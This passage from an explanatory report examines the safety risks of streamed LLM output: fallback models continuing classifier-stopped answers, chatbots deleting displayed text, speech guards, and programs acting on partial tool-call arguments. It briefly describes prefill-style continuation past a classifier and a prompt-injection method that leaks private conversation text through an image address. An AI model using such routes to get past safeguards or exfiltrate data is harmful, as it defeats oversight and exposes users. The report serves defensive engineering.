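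The same half-answer is discarded in one setting and kept as the opening of a valid response in another. One practical reason to continue is that the reader has already seen the opening, and a fresh answer underneath might repeat or contradict it. The flagged text may also be harmless, since Anthropic acknowledges that legitimate work in cybersecurity, the life sciences and machine learning can set off its classifiers. Anthropic adjusts the safeguards to each model's abilities, so a less capable model may be allowed to answer a request that the stronger one had to decline.

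If the classifier was right, though, continuing is the worse choice. The harmful text stays on the screen, and the next model starts from an opening it didn't write, much as it would after a prefill. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted most prefills in the Huawei test, but none of those openings were written by a stronger Claude model, as the opening would be here.

Two safeguards reduce this risk. In the default setting, Anthropic chooses the fallback model by type of violation, and some types have no fallback, so the refusal stands. The fallback model can also refuse. To measure the remaining risk, Anthropic could take responses that its classifiers correctly stopped, have the fallback model continue half of them and answer the other half from scratch, and compare how harmful the results are. Until this is tested, developers of sensitive applications have good reason to turn streaming off when they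 turn fallback on.

### Deleting an answer the reader has seen

The best-known cases of withdrawal involve political censorship. Fortune (2025) reported that when people asked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek about Tiananmen Square, it began to write about the 1989 massacre, then deleted the answer and suggested talking about something else. The German broadcaster DW asked it in English whether Taiwan is a sovereign state. DeepSeek gave a detailed 662-word answer and deleted it seconds later.

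*Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a third case, in which DeepSeek was listing Chinese Nobel laureates. Several scientists' names had appeared, followed by "Liu", the start of the dissident Liu Xiaobo's name, when the entire text vanished. His name apparently triggered the deletion, which also removed the harmless names before it.

These services were suppressing accurate information rather than protecting readers, but a safety filter that withdraws text works the same way and has the same limits. At 50 tokens a second, a model takes about 18 seconds to write a 662-word answer, and an ordinary reader gets through about 70 words in that time. DW's journalists evidently kept a copy of the deleted answer, because their article quotes it.

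Withdrawing text also depends on the program on the reader's device, which has to carry out the server's instruction to remove it. The program can't delete screenshots or text the reader has pasted elsewhere, so removing text quickly mainly protects people who came across it by accident.

### Whether readers can disregard what they read

People often keep relying on a claim after someone retracts it. Psychologists have studied this for decades and call it the continued influence effect. In a typical experiment, described in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, people read a news report about a waterworks that shut down because of dead fish. They first read that a company is to blame for dumping toxic chemicals, and later that no evidence incriminates it. Many still agree afterwards that the company should take responsibility.

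Corrections usually reduce people's reliance on a false claim, but *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* notes that they often don't reduce it to the level of people who never saw the claim. The claim can still influence even people who remember the correction, according to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*.

On average, the influence of misinformation that remains after a correction seems to be small. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a correlation of −0.05 for the remaining influence, which is close to zero and only just statistically significant. Results also vary with the subject. *Did he or didn’t he?* describes the evidence on impressions of other people as mixed.

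In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT write a one-sided article in favour of trickle-down economics. In two experiments with 1,223 participants in total, the article influenced people's reasoning whether they believed a person or an AI had written it. ChatGPT's standard notice that it can make mistakes made no difference. A specific rebuttal reduced the article's influence, and a rebuttal combined with an earlier warning about AI text removed it.

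These findings transfer best to misleading claims, such as the answer that recommends mixing bleach and ammonia before calling it dangerous. If a filter deletes the first sentence and shows "Let's talk about something else", the reader never learns that the advice was wrong. The experiments tested explicit corrections, so they are not evidence that silent deletion works as well. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work better when they come from the source of the false claim, and less well after a delay. A chatbot that corrects itself a second after the mistake has both advantages. For this kind of error, a service would do better to let the model finish its warning, or to replace the text with a clear statement of what was wrong.

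The results of these experiments transfer poorly to dangerous instructions. A working recipe for a toxin still works after it is retracted, whether or not the reader trusts the chatbot. The risk then depends on how much of it the reader remembers or has saved, which the experiments didn't measure. They also didn't measure the distress that a cruel or graphic passage can cause.

The amount of reading also differs. Spearing and colleagues kept each page of their 529-word article on the screen for at least a tenth of a second per word, so that participants had time to read it. Someone who sees text vanish after four seconds may have read 16 words. A briefly displayed answer could therefore influence people less than the article did in the laboratory. A study could test this by showing people a streamed answer and then deleting it, correcting it or leaving it in place.

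### Speech

A service can't withdraw speech that someone has already heard. It can only stop talking and add a correction. But speech has an advantage over text, because a model can generate speech faster than the service plays it. The unplayed part serves as a hold-back buffer without making the listener wait longer.

OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents* describes a system in which a guard reads a transcript of the speech every 100 characters, and once more when the transcript is complete. OpenAI says the guard can often cut off unsafe output before the user hears it.

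Suppose the voice speaks 2.5 words a second and the server produces speech four times as fast. The guard first checks the response after about 17 words, which the server produces in 1.7 seconds. By then the listener has heard four words. The server's lead grows as the response continues, and it reaches word 60 after 6 seconds, while the voice takes 24. Harm in the first few words is therefore the hardest to stop. To catch it, a service has to delay the start of the speech or check the opening sooner.

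The buffer protects the listener only if the service can empty it. Pydantic, which makes developer tools, warns that speech the model has already produced keeps playing after the model is stopped. In its library, the command that interrupts the model doesn't clear the audio waiting at the local speaker, so the application has to clear it separately. If it doesn't, the user will hear the harmful sentence to the end even if the guard triggers in time.

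Unplayed text also needs to be removed from the conversation record. When a user interrupts the voice, the application can report to OpenAI's server how much of the audio was played. The server then deletes the unplayed audio and its transcript, so the model doesn't continue as if the user had heard it. Doing the same after a guard triggers would keep unheard harmful text from influencing the model's next answer.

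All of this relies on a transcript, so the guard can't detect tone of voice, and a sentence that looks calm in writing may be a threat when spoken. Yu and colleagues regard audio as an open problem for their method, because harm may build up continuously in the sound, with no sentence boundary at which to check for it.

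## Programs that act on unfinished output

A program can act on half a sentence, whereas a person usually waits for the rest. Text that arrives a second later may not reverse what the program did. The risk is greatest when the model calls a tool, because the text is then an instruction to pay, delete or send something.

### Reading a call before it is complete

A tool call consists of the tool's name and its arguments, usually in a JSON object such as `{"order": 42, "amount": 1500}`. An ordinary JSON parser rejects this object until the closing brace arrives. Developers who want the arguments sooner can use a partial parser, which fills in the missing ending. LangChain, a toolkit for building AI applications, includes one called `parse_partial_json`.

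Programs usually read unfinished output in order to display it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes interfaces that show a search query while the model is still writing it, and OpenAI's *Function calling* presents streamed arguments as a way to show progress. Showing a half-written query does no harm. But if the same screen asks the user to approve a payment, the approval button has to stay inactive until the call is complete, because the user could otherwise approve an amount before all its digits have arrived.

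Chat interfaces can also act on partial text without any tool call. If an interface makes web addresses clickable as they arrive, an address ending in ".com" may briefly work as a link before the model extends it to ".community", which is a different site. The browser contacts a server as soon as the interface displays an image. An attacker who plants instructions in a document can try to make the model write an image address that contains private text from the conversation. Deleting the image afterwards doesn't undo the request, so the interface has to check the complete address before loading anything.

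### When a valid beginning means something else

Suppose the fragments received so far are `{"order": 42, "amount": 1`. A partial parser adds the missing closing brace and returns an amount of 1. The next fragment is `500}`, which makes the amount 1500. A program that pays as soon as it has an amount will pay 1. If it pays again after the update, it will have paid 1501 in total.

A program that runs a database command before the model finishes writing it can delete the wrong data. Suppose the model is writing `DELETE FROM orders WHERE id = 42`, which deletes one row. If the program runs the command when only `DELETE FROM orders` has arrived, it deletes every row in the table, because that part is already a complete command.

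A guard that checks for harmful text may flag neither example, before or after the call is complete, because a small number is harmless and deletion commands are ordinary code. The response can therefore pass that guard at both the response level and the prefix level while the program does serious damage. A stricter guard could flag any deletion without a condition, but it would also flag many correct commands just before the model wrote the condition.

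JSON offers some protection if no program repairs it, because a complete object ends with a closing brace and so can't be the beginning of a longer one. Numbers and database commands have no such ending. In a disputed security fix for the AI SDK, *fix(security): prevent streaming tool calls from finalizing on parsable partial JSON*, gr2m (2026) warned that the toolkit could run a tool as soon as its arguments parsed, giving the example of `{"query": "test"}` as an early stage of `{"query": "test", "limit": 10}`. The shorter object never appears while the longer one is being written, because the longer one has a comma where the shorter one has its closing brace. A reviewer objected to the argument, and NewReleases' *github vercel/ai @ai-sdk/groq@4.0.0-beta.2* lists the change alongside the reversal of an "incorrect fix". The warning is therefore poor evidence of a defect in that toolkit. It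 would apply to a program that ran tools on the output of a partial parser, which adds the missing brace itself.

By default, Anthropic's server waits until each argument is complete and validates it before sending it. According to Anthropic's *Fine-grained tool streaming*, developers can turn this off to get large arguments sooner. Even with this default, a program can still read half a value, as in Anthropic's example of a city name cut off at "San Fra". A program can also receive one complete argument before the rest of the call. If a deletion tool takes the table and the condition as separate arguments, the table may arrive before the condition.

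### Starting tools early

Developers start tools early because agents spend much of their time waiting for them to finish. *SPORK* (2026) measured this wait at 16%, 19% and 37% of total running time on three sets of tasks.

Xu, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Conveyor*, ran tools while the model was still writing. Their Python interpreter executed each line of code as soon as it was complete, so it could load a plotting library while the model wrote the lines that used it. If writing takes $g$ seconds and the tool takes $t$, the time for both together is

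$$\max(g, t) \le L \le g + t$$

Running a tool while the model is still writing can at best halve the total time, when the writing and the tool take equally long. In one set of tests, the largest speedup was 38.8%, on a task that combined searches with a calculation. That figure is the old time divided by the new one, so the task took about 28% less time. Database and calculator tools gained almost nothing because they finish so quickly. An early start would therefore save little time on a deletion that takes a few milliseconds.

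Reading a call's arguments before the call is finished is safer when the program uses them only to reject the call. In another test, the model requested local news but left the state out of the location. Checking the location as soon as it was complete revealed the mistake almost five times as fast as waiting for the whole call. The program loses nothing by stopping there if no later text could correct the mistake.

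Some newer systems guess a tool call before the model has written it. In *SPECMEM*, Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026) guessed calls from each user's earlier ones and simulated a program running the guesses immediately. Each simulation had 400 calls, about 45% of them to tools with irreversible effects, such as transferring money. A guess counted as wrong if the user now wanted to act on a different object.

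| Rule | Wrong irreversible actions | Early runs without irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Run every guess | 124 | 255 |
| Run risky guesses only if the request closely resembles an earlier one | 40 | 244 |
| Run risky tools only after the model confirms the call | 0 | 214 |

The last rule's count is always zero because it never runs a risky guess. In the simulation, it also delayed 41 correct guesses. The other counts depend on the mix of calls that the researchers chose.

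The better evidence against relying on similarity comes from replaying benchmark requests. Some wrong guesses came from earlier requests with a similarity score of 0.9995 out of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 still let through 33% to 60% of the wrong guesses. This isn't surprising, since requests that need different actions can differ by one character, as with requests to refund order 41 and order 42.

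### Actions that can and can't be undone

*Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) permits starting a guessed tool call early if the tool only reads data, if the corrected call will overwrite the first, or if the system can hold back the effect until a check passes. Immediately sending an email or charging a card meets none of these conditions. The paper rules out guessing such calls, however large the expected saving, because its formula counts only the computation wasted by a wrong guess.

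| Action | If the early call was wrong | Safe to start early? |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a record | The program discards the result | Usually |
| Save a draft or prepare a database change | The program discards it | Yes, if nothing takes effect before the check |
| Set the status of order 42 | The corrected call overwrites it | Only if the order number is final |
| Send an email or charge a card | The effect remains | No |

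In the third row, a program that acts when the order number is still "4" changes order 4, and the corrected call then changes order 42 without restoring order 4. Song and colleagues make the related point that an operation can have the same result when repeated and still do harm. For example, deleting the wrong file loses it, even though repeating the deletion does no further damage. Even a lookup can have a lasting effect if it sends private text to an outside server.

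Other recent systems separate effects they can contain from effects they can't. *TomasuLLM* (2026) hides the effects of a guessed action until the model writes the matching call and the system validates the result. *AOSpec* (2026) uses sandboxes that can restore files and processes, and excludes any effect it can't isolate. *Speculative Interaction Agents* (2026) starts calls while the user is still supplying information, but holds back unsafe tools until the request is final and the model has stopped revising its calls.

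Stopping the stream doesn't undo an action that has already happened. tianpan.co's *The Streaming Abort That Left the Side Effect Billable* (2026), an engineer's blog post, compares this to a database client that disconnects after the database has saved a change. The change remains even though the client never received confirmation. An interface that shows "cancelled" after the action has happened misleads the user.

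### Calls that break off

A model can reach its length limit in the middle of a tool call. In *Tool Call Didn't Pass Parameters Properly*, a support thread from the voice-agent company Vapi, an assistant limited to 250 tokens produced some speech and then a call with nine arguments, but ran out of tokens before the closing braces. The software turned the incomplete JSON into an empty object, which the customer's server rejected. A tool with only optional arguments might have accepted the empty object and run with default values.

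Some developers repair such calls selectively. A contributor to the coding tool BitFun, nonoqing, proposed closing the open text and brackets when a call to write a file reaches the limit. Partial shell commands and edits would still fail, because running them is unsafe. Even a repaired file write can replace a complete file with part of a new one, so the program should keep the old version and mark the new one as incomplete.

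A signal that a tool call's arguments have ended doesn't prove that they are complete. According to OpenAI's reference page for *response.function_call_arguments.done*, an event in its interface for live conversations, the server also sends the event when a response is interrupted, incomplete or cancelled. A half-written call can also get an ordinary end marker when a classifier stops Claude partway and Anthropic's server passes the request to a fallback model, because the server closes whatever block of output was open. A program therefore also has to check why the response ended. NewReleases' *github vercel/ai ai@7.0.70* lists such a check, added to the AI SDK in August 2026, which prevents automatic tool execution after an "unsafe finish reason".

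When developers send back a conversation in which the model switched, Anthropic tells them to leave out every client-side tool call (a call to a tool that runs in the developer's application) from before the last switch, whether finished or half-written. Calls to tools on Anthropic's servers stay in the conversation if they already have a result. The fallback model receives only the text from before the switch, not these client-side calls. If an application issued a refund as soon as the call's arguments were complete, the fallback model could request the same refund again.

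The documented defects mostly led to visible errors. kmw10693 reported that incomplete fragments caused parsing errors in Spring AI, a toolkit for Java developers. In the AI module for the website software Drupal, incomplete arguments could crash the program, according to *TypeError in streamed tool-call reconstruction when decoded function arguments are null*. These failures stop the program before it acts. None of these reports describes a wrong payment or deletion, and the 124 wrong actions in SPECMEM occurred only in a simulation. The danger is clear from how the software works, but no one has measured how often it causes harm.

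### Checks that run too late

A safety check on the response may not cover the actions an agent takes while writing it. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, part of the documentation for its agent toolkit, explains that checks on the user's request run alongside the model by default, so the agent may already have run tools by the time a check fails. Checks on the output are applied only to the final answer, after any tools have run.

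The toolkit also has checks that run before a tool does, but they don't apply to tools hosted by OpenAI or to the built-in tools for shell commands, computer control and file patches. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends placing validation next to the tool that creates the effect, and getting human approval before cancellations, edits and shell commands. AWS shows a similar setup with separate checks for the user's message, the tool's arguments before it runs, and its result.

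The guards in Drupal's AI module act only on complete output. In *Add streaming-aware guardrails that can buffer and evaluate content in real-time*, marcus_johansson proposed holding text back from the point where a pattern appears and releasing it after a check. This should suit tool calls well, because a call has a definite beginning and end.

### Validate the whole call, then run it once

A program can show streamed arguments to a user, but it should treat them as provisional until the response has ended. For any tool with lasting effects, it can then proceed in this order:

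1. Confirm that the response ended normally with a tool call, and not because of a length limit, refusal or lost connection.
2. Parse the original arguments without repairing them.
3. Check them against the tool's schema, which lists the permitted arguments and their types.
4. Check that this user may take this action on this object, and ask for approval if necessary.
5. Record the call's identifier, run the tool, and refuse to run the same call again.

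The first step is essential, because an amount cut short from 1500 to 1 still fits the schema. If the schema requires every argument, a repaired call will usually fail the third step, unless the text broke off inside the last argument. Better design can remove some of the danger. For example, a deletion tool could accept only an order number and let the application write the database command, so that no partial command could delete the whole table.

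OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes function calls follow the schema, but it still warns on its reference page *Streaming events* that models don't always generate valid JSON, and tells developers to validate the arguments before running a function. Anthropic tells developers not to run a tool when its arguments are invalid, and to return the faulty text to the model as an error.

Recording the identifier prevents the program from running the same call twice. However, a connection can fail after a payment goes through but before the confirmation arrives. If the payment service accepts a unique key with each request, the program can safely retry with the same key.

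Waiting for the complete call usually adds little delay. At 50 tokens a second, a model writes a 40-token call in 0.8 seconds, though a program that waits for the whole response also waits for anything the model writes after the call. A program can still start searches and other harmless lookups early and hold payments and deletions until the call is complete.
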